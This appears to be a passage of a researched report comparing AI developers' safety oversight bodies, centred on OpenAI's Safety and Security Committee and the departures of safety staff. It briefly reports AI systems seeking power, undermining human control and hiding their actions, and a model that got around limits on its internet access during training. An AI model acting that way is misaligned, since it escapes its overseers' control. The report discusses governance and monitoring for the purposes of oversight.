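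The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The SSC's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit is especially useful here, because management is most likely to want looser rules under competitive pressure.

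### Who has joined and left since September 2024?

OpenAI's only known change to the committee since September 2024 is the addition of Paul Christiano. As of early December 2026, no independent member is known to have left.

| Member | On the committee since | On the PBC's board? | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 (chair from September 2024) | No, but he can observe its meetings | Machine learning professor |
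| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Retired US Army general |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No, but he is a nonvoting observer | AI safety researcher |

Not For Private Gain listed the Foundation's directors in September 2026, and all four of the committee's members from 2024 were still among them. This is good evidence that the committee has been stable, but not proof, because a director can leave the committee without leaving the board.

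### Why did Paul Christiano join?

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and to the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

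According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation but only a nonvoting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit.

In his statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He called these numbers subjective and not the output of a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

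His argument depends on two developments that could reinforce each other. The first is the full automation of AI research, which he thought could be several months to several years away. Algorithms might then improve more in six months than they had in the previous decade or so. The second is the training of AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might teach them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

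He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Developers could improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. He was encouraged that the other SSC members, the board and OpenAI's leadership took the issues seriously, but he said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

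Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's experience and technical judgement would strengthen the committee's work. Kolter had been the only AI researcher on the committee, so Christiano is the second member who can question test results in detail. But much of the danger Christiano describes would arise during training or internal use, where the committee's power to order a stop is least certain.

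According to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, as a senior technical adviser, from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal almost certainly concerns his government work, because that is his title at CAISI and the same recusal on the SSC would leave him with almost nothing to do. It prevents him from judging OpenAI for the government while he helps to oversee the company, and from evaluating competitors' models. It also means that CAISI loses his help with evaluations.

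### How independent are the members?

The SSC passes the simplest test of independence, since no member works for OpenAI. Other tests produce a more mixed result.

**Seats on both boards.** In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman therefore help govern the business and also decide whether its launches are safe. The mission-only rule is meant to keep commercial interests out of the safety decisions. Directors on both boards must also take annual training on their duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

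An advantage of this arrangement is that directors who attend the PBC's meetings should hear about its plans early, while those plans are still easy to change. But the overlap weakens the Foundation's strongest sanction, which is to remove the PBC's directors. If the PBC ignored the SSC, most of the people who could remove its directors would be PBC directors themselves.

To reduce the overlap, the memoranda required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director besides the SSC's chair sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano seems to fill that role. He clearly meets Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director. If that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, though this seems a strained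 reading of a condition meant to add independence.

Kolter, the SSC's chair, has the strongest formal protection from divided loyalties because the memoranda bar the chair from the PBC's board. They still let him attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He must receive everything the PBC's directors regularly get, plus any other safety and security information that goes to them. He can therefore learn about risks that the SSC's briefings leave out, but only if management has told the PBC's board about them.

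The California memorandum has no similar rule for the other members. It requires three of the PBC's committees, including the one for audit and risk, to consist entirely of independent directors, but sets no such requirement for the SSC. The memorandum would therefore allow the Foundation's board to put Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member. Doing so would conflict with OpenAI's 2024 promise of an "independent" committee, and might also conflict with the unpublished written consent. Altman's return would cause an outcry, but the safeguard against it is weaker than the rule that keeps the chair off the PBC's board.

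**Pay and financial interests.** The California memorandum does not regulate what SSC members earn or what investments they hold. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the SSC. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a major customer of OpenAI.

That tie would not necessarily fail the test for audit committees, which bans fees from the company to the director, because here the money goes from D'Angelo's company to OpenAI. But a large customer wants good access to new models, so D'Angelo could have a business reason to dislike a delay in releasing one. He did vote to dismiss Altman in 2023, which is good evidence that he is willing to oppose Altman.

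The California memorandum does define independence for the PBC's board. A majority of its directors must not be employees or managers, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the board itself decides whether a relationship is compromising, so directors judge their own independence and that of their colleagues.

Christiano worked at OpenAI for several years, and neither his statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions whether he still has a financial interest in the company. If he does, disclosing it would help people judge his independence.

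The committee's members serve part-time. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the PBC. The Foundation had no chief executive, and its first full-time hires, in March 2026, worked mainly on grants and general operations. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

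The Foundation has plenty of money, since its stake in the PBC is worth close to $200 billion by the campaign's estimate. The California memorandum also requires the PBC to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The SSC may have help that outsiders don't know about. But employees on loan from the PBC would be checking their own employer's work, so the committee would be better off with at least a few technical staff whose careers don't depend on the company.

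The Foundation's board chooses the SSC's members, and the California memorandum does not stop it from replacing them without a reason. The attorney general has a right to advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. Removing Kolter or Christiano just after they had halted a model would attract a lot of attention from the press and both attorneys general, which gives them some protection, but only if the halt becomes public.

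### The case for the structure and the case against it

Jennings presented the 2025 conditions as a serious constraint on OpenAI, saying that the company had accepted, after "a long and intensive negotiation", a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also described concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

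The officials to whom OpenAI made its commitments have a strong legal case, because they can go to court and OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the state's written agreement. Bonta's office can meet senior PBC staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year. But the memorandum does not guarantee regular meetings with the SSC, which decides whether a model is safe.

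OpenAI's argument relies more on the people involved. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that its governance is stronger with people who will "challenge prevailing assumptions". Appointing someone who had just said that OpenAI was not on track supports this, since a company that wanted a compliant committee could easily have found a less worried candidate.

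Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers against the company. In October 2025 Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the SSC had formally asked for delays weakens that claim. Not For Private Gain accepts that the SSC has the power to halt releases and rates OpenAI as compliant on that point. It raises doubts about overlapping boards, missing staff and whether anyone told the committee about the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

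These doubts are more serious than any gap in the wording of the veto, because they concern whether the SSC would know when to use the veto. A committee of part-time directors can read a launch report and ask good questions, but would find it much harder to notice that the report leaves out a warning sign from an internal test, especially if the staff who saw the sign did not understand it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A year earlier he had accepted a structure in which the SSC was supposed to prevent such failures.

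## How do other AI developers arrange this oversight, and who has left it?

Of OpenAI's main competitors, only Anthropic has publicly given a body outside management the power to choose directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board, which has a safety and risk committee. Google and Microsoft have relied on councils of executives and staff, and the safety policies of Meta and xAI name no committee of directors for model safety. Two trustees left Anthropic's trust because their other work could conflict with the role. The departure that most resembled a protest was at Google in 2019, when a member of an outside council resigned days before the company closed it.

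### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

The trustees elect directors through their Class T shares, a special class of Anthropic stock. Anthropic had five directors when it announced the trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one director, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic expected them to choose a majority within four years.

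The board now has seven members, and Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust have been a majority since Vas Narasimhan joined. The other six directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; Yasmin Razavi; Jay Kreps; Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The power to elect a board majority is strong but slow to use. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove its own directors but cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would need directors who agreed, and might have to replace some first. The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a single launch, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do with one decision. Unlike the SSC, however, the trust can change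 who oversees every later launch.

### What the share listing changes

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026. In November, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation (PBC). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, puts the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion.

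The listing documents give most of the control to two shares. The trust holds one, a Class T share, and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a company made up of Anthropic's seven cofounders, holds the other. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and a majority of the cofounders decides how to cast them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. People who buy ordinary shares will together have the remaining 49.9% of those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

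The trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. The other news reports say the trust has a majority and don't mention the consent rule, so the rule is somewhat uncertain.

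If the report is right, the trust's three directors and the three elected by other shareholders could take opposite sides in a vote to replace Dario Amodei. The seventh director would then decide the vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's agreement.

Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of its board, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help decide who gets the seventh seat.

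Anthropic's closest equivalent to the SSC is its board's safety and risk committee. The committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, do not work for Anthropic. But it is unclear whether they can stop a release or only advise on it, and whether any rule keeps executives off the committee. If either member left, the committee would lose half its membership.

Unlike the trustees, the directors they appoint can have a financial stake in Anthropic. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, that a charitable fund he set up may buy up to $300 million worth in the offering, and that Liddell may buy $3 million worth. Directors often own shares in their companies, but if Liddell goes ahead, he will be judging risks for a company he has invested in.

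Listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. To bring such a suit against a private PBC, they need a 2% stake, which would be worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation. In a listed PBC, $2 million of stock is enough. This won't necessarily help safety, because investors could sue over their own financial interests instead.

Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board each year, which would give directors some protection after an expensive safety decision.

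### Who decides whether Anthropic's models are safe enough?

The trust chooses directors, but managers make most decisions about models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies, describes how decisions are made under version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026.

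Anthropic sets out its evidence about a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks in a Risk Report. The responsible scaling officer, the employee who runs the scaling policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The chief executive then makes the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and colleagues' feedback to the board and the trust. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether either body could veto the decision.

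Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a report when the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that releasing a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes this requirement as one of the policy's special oversight commitments. Requiring outside approval here is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting.

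Version 3.2 gave the trust better access to information. Anthropic says that the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, that its choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval, and that it must brief the trust regularly. Because the trustees are not closely involved in the company's daily work, it matters that they can check management's account against the opinion of a reviewer whom management did not choose alone.

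Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. About once a year, Anthropic will also pay an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. They can bypass the responsible scaling officer by going to an executive who does not report to that officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving outsiders more to examine than most developers do.

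But the policy contains fewer firm promises than it once did. Anthropic used to commit to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 replaced that with a weaker commitment that depends partly on what competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The change also weakens the trust, because trustees who thought a model too dangerous would no longer have a clear rule to hold management to.

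### Who has left Anthropic's trust?

The first five trustees included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; and Neil Buddy Shah, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The other two were Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, and Zach Robinson, who led the charity Effective Ventures in the US.

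Matheny stepped down in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that later became CAISI. Both explanations are plausible, because RAND advises governments on AI policy and the institute evaluates developers' models. Neither man publicly called his departure a protest.

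The trustees' conflicts of interest came from outside work that made a role at Anthropic awkward, whereas Altman was too close to OpenAI's business to oversee it independently. Experts who can judge an AI developer are often useful to governments and research institutes too, so an oversight body that depends on them should expect to lose some to such conflicts.

Anthropic lost two of its five trustees within eight months of announcing the trust. The next known appointment was Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in 2025. The trust seems to have been short of members for about a year, just as its share of the board was supposed to be growing.

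Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined later, and Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. That makes eight people named to a trust designed for five, so at least one more trustee must have left, probably because a one-year term expired.

The change in expertise may matter more than the number of departures. Christiano was an AI safety researcher, while Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke come from national security, law and economics, which should help with questions about governments and institutions. But the trust now approves outside reviewers of technical Risk Reports, and it could do this better with at least one trustee who has worked on AI safety research.

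Anthropic's other overseers have changed too. Luke Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024 to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. That October, cofounder Sam McCandlish handed the role of responsible scaling officer to another cofounder, Jared Kaplan. Like Altman, McCandlish gave up an oversight role and kept his job, but his successor was also an insider.

### Could anyone override the trust?

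Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' agreement. The required share rises as the trust gains power. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the ailabwatch newsletter, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajority had to be, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors could get rid of the trust.

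Anthropic answers that the trust is an experiment and that the company may need to correct mistakes in its design. It raises the threshold over time because it expects to learn from experience, and because the stakes will grow. The trust is entitled to notice before the company takes steps that could significantly change it. It is reasonable to keep some way to change the arrangement, since poorly chosen trustees could do damage and nobody else could remove them.

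The trust is a weaker defence if the founders can also use the supermajority rule to overrule it. If that rule survives the listing and counts the founders' votes, other investors could never overrule the trust without the founders. But the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes. If the threshold were two-thirds, they would need only about a third of the remaining votes, though the actual threshold may be higher.

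Someone who commented on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* had a different reason for thinking the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice, which was that the company's own lawyers seemed to doubt that its powers could legally be used. A remark that seemed to come from Anthropic's general counsel suggested that the law limited how far the company could put the public ahead of shareholders. The commenter thought this was probably wrong, because a public benefit corporation's board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court, even if it expected the company's value to fall sharply, as long as it had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process.

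Law and politics professors have raised similar doubts about the listing. Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley told Head Topics that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said the real test would come when serving the public became costly.

Anthropic defends the founders' power by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' pledge to give 80% of their wealth to charity is some evidence of this. Their control should make it harder for investors to push the company into an unsafe launch. But it doesn't protect the public if the founders themselves make a bad decision, which is when an independent trust would be most useful.

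### Google's internal councils

Google has no known equivalent of the SSC or Anthropic's trust. Staff councils review the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. An earlier version (2.0) of DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, named three councils that could approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

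Executives run the DeepMind councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Like other staff councils, these depend on management, which can reassign or remove their members.

The current framework, version 3.1 from April 2026, is less specific. Google DeepMind may release a model only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a designated decision-maker in the framework, or tell which body, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes. The framework describes no audit and names no board committee on risk.

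Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, so it must have an audit committee, but it does not have to have one for model safety. No departure from the DeepMind councils has attracted public attention. Few people outside Google would notice one, because the framework does not list the members.

### Google's outside council of 2019

Google once tried a purely advisory outside panel. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work.

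The council's membership drew objections immediately. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, resigned within days, writing that he did not believe the council was the right forum for him to do this work. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

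The council closed before it had reviewed anything, so it provides little evidence about whether outside advice improves models. Its collapse does show how vulnerable such a panel is, because employees who wanted one member gone had no formal way to remove her, and Google could end the council with a short announcement. Acquisti's departure probably did not cause the closure by itself, as the larger pressure came from Google's own staff.

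### Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI developed a joint safety review in 2021 through the Deployment Safety Board. They agreed that models that reached certain levels of capability would need the board's review before release. In 2023 Microsoft said that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. The board was made up of representatives of the two companies, so it had limited independence from the people launching the models.

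Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, says this review process failed in practice. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. When she asked for the records, she found it had approved only one. The outside directors also learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's prior approval.

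The claim about the tests in India is well supported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made it publicly in 2024. Microsoft first disputed it, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Mira Murati's testimony about a later model that did not go through an internal safety review seems to concern the same board.

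These cases show that a required review works only if the company is willing to wait for it. The joint board could not object to a test it hadn't heard about, and OpenAI's directors could not enforce its decisions while they had the wrong information. The cases don't show that any of the models was dangerous.

It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The SSC has had legally backed power over OpenAI's releases since October 2025, which reduces OpenAI's need for a joint review. But the SSC does not oversee Microsoft, so it cannot replace the joint board when Microsoft releases a model to its own customers. No member is known to have left the joint board in protest.

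### Meta and xAI

Meta gives the decision to release a model to one executive. Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with help from other reviewers if necessary. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The director reports to the chief AI officer, who must approve every release.

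This makes it clear who is responsible, which Google DeepMind's framework does not do. But the chief AI officer oversees both the models and the safety process, so Meta has the conflict of interest that OpenAI removed when Altman left the SSC. Meta's board of directors oversees compliance in general, but the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's framework does not specify any board power over releases or describe any internal or external audit. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content rather than models.

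Meta promises to publish a report on each major model release, including test results, safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders can use these reports to question a release decision afterwards, though Meta can redact them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published even less about who decides. Its risk management framework dates from August 2025 and gives individual "risk owners" responsibility for reducing particular risks, but it names no oversight body and does not explain who approves a release. It also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh a risk that a test has identified. A bad result therefore need not stop anything.

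xAI's legal structure offers little reassurance. The company became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, in 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, but still described itself as one in court a year later. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since listed its shares. Like Alphabet, it therefore needs an audit committee but not a safety committee.

Neither Meta nor xAI has publicly documented a committee of directors for model safety. Either company could still have one, because a board can form a committee or assign model safety to an existing one without announcing it. But if members of an unannounced committee resigned over a dangerous model, the public might never learn that they had overseen model safety.

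### What the AI Safety Index grades mean

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of these companies, although it leaves out Microsoft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public documents and on survey answers from five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but not xAI.

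Reviewers grade against a fixed standard, from A (best) to F (fail). Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades for each area. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

These grades show less about safety committees than the name suggests. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Only one covers the company's structure. Anthropic's B therefore doesn't show that its trust works, and Meta got a lower grade partly because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

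The index considers who approves models under a separate area, safety frameworks, which also covers how companies identify and reduce risks. The five companies rank in the same order there, with grades of B-, C+, C, C- and D. This makes the ranking a little more convincing, though the institute cannot verify most of what companies claim about themselves.

The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so the reviewers could not consider the voting power that Anthropic later gave its founders, the Hugging Face attack in July, or Christiano's appointment to the SSC. The grades in the table are for each company's governance as a whole, not for the particular body.

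| Developer and body | Who sits on it | Who can remove them | Can it stop a model? | Known departures | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Five directors who don't work for OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Yes for a release; less clear for training | Altman, Taylor and the staff members, in 2024 | C |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Only if approval relies heavily on marginal risk | Matheny, Christiano and at least one other | B |
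| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Two outside directors | Probably the board | Unclear | None known | B |
| Google: internal councils | Executives and other staff | Management | Unclear | None known | C- (Google DeepMind) |
| Google: outside council of 2019 | Eight outside experts | Google | No | Acquisti, before Google closed it | Closed before the index began |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Deployment Safety Board | Representatives of both companies | Probably each company's management | In principle, but Microsoft ran a test without its review | None known | Microsoft not graded |
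| Meta: chief AI officer, with general oversight by the board | An executive | Management | Yes, the officer can refuse approval | None known | D+ |
| xAI: no oversight body documented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | F |

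## What do departures of safety staff change for the committee?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learns about models mainly from the company's safety staff and their managers, so it can lose a source of information whenever one of them leaves. Many leaders of OpenAI's safety work left between May 2024 and October 2026, but only some blamed the company's approach to safety. The dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 probably matters most to the committee, because it gave the remaining staff a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

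### The departures of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its Superalignment team, which researched how to control highly capable AI. Sutskever did not publicly criticise OpenAI's safety work when he left, but Leike did, partly over resources. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across the research organisation.

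OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) later that month, after the company had dissolved the Superalignment team, so the committee never heard from the team. The SSC reviews evidence and cannot replace the researchers who produce it, although The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* describes it as the team's replacement.

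Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including John Schulman, a member of the first SSC. The committee spent its first three months reviewing OpenAI's safety processes while people who understood them were leaving.

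OpenAI later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness in 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Closing Mission Alignment probably made little difference to the SSC, because OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission.

### Safety moves under research

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company in July 2026. He had joined in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, so he managed much of the evidence that the SSC needs. He is not known to have given a safety reason for leaving.

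His exit was part of a reorganisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced the reorganisation in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. The attack on Hugging Face came to light later that month, so the reorganisation was not a response to it.

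Chen's reason was that safety work should be part of developing new models. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This is a good argument, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can find problems only after developers have made most of the choices that caused them. Safety staff who work alongside developers should also be able to tell the SSC more, and sooner.

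The objection is that a separate safety team can push back against people whose job is to make models more capable. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, sets out both arguments and asks who gets to push back when the safest decision would delay a product, once the two jobs are intertwined. Stan points out that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

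The merger could give the SSC better information but fewer independent accounts. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a test shows that a model is hiding its intentions, and the team that trained the model disagrees. If safety and research have separate heads, the dispute may have to go to someone above both, and the committee has a better chance of hearing about it. If both teams answer to Glaese, she can settle the dispute herself, and the committee may receive a single agreed account. Even if she settled every dispute correctly, the committee would find it harder to know when its own staff experts had disagreed.

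The head of safety systems also no longer has a seat on the committee. In May 2024 Weng ran safety systems and was a member of the SSC, so she could raise a problem there directly. Heidecke and Jain have had the same job without a seat. This is a drawback of making the committee independent, and it makes the committee's private contact with safety staff more important.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

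In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

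An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's article had repeated the claim without first asking OpenAI for comment, which she later acknowledged was a mistake.

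The two accounts differ mostly over the word "disbanded". In both, different people handle different risks, and OpenAI does not dispute that they work within existing teams. The remaining question is whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin originally wrote that no single team did. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews test results for management, also considers the risks together before a launch.

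A single team could still have been more useful to the SSC than several specialists with the same manager. Its members would see one another's results every week, so they could notice early when a weakness in one test affected another. Jain has many other duties, and the SAG sees results only after staff have written them up. The reorganisation may work well, but it leaves the committee with fewer people who can describe a model's dangers as a whole.

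### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned around the end of September 2026, and The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October. In it he wrote that he had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he led transparency work on the safety team. Some news outlets overstated his position, including Mint, which called him the leader of the Safety Systems team. Heidecke held that job until July, followed by Jain.

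Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He therefore knew what the company had promised and what its tests had found.

He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that trial and error guarantees some failures, and that these will do more damage as models become more capable. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* describes one of his examples, a model that got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

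Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add backups so that one fault or human error does not cause a disaster. He also called for new science to make sure more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. He cited Paul Christiano, the SSC's newest member, on the risk of losing control of AI, and concluded that the industry could no longer count on fixing its mistakes afterwards.

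OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* also quotes a statement from the company that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

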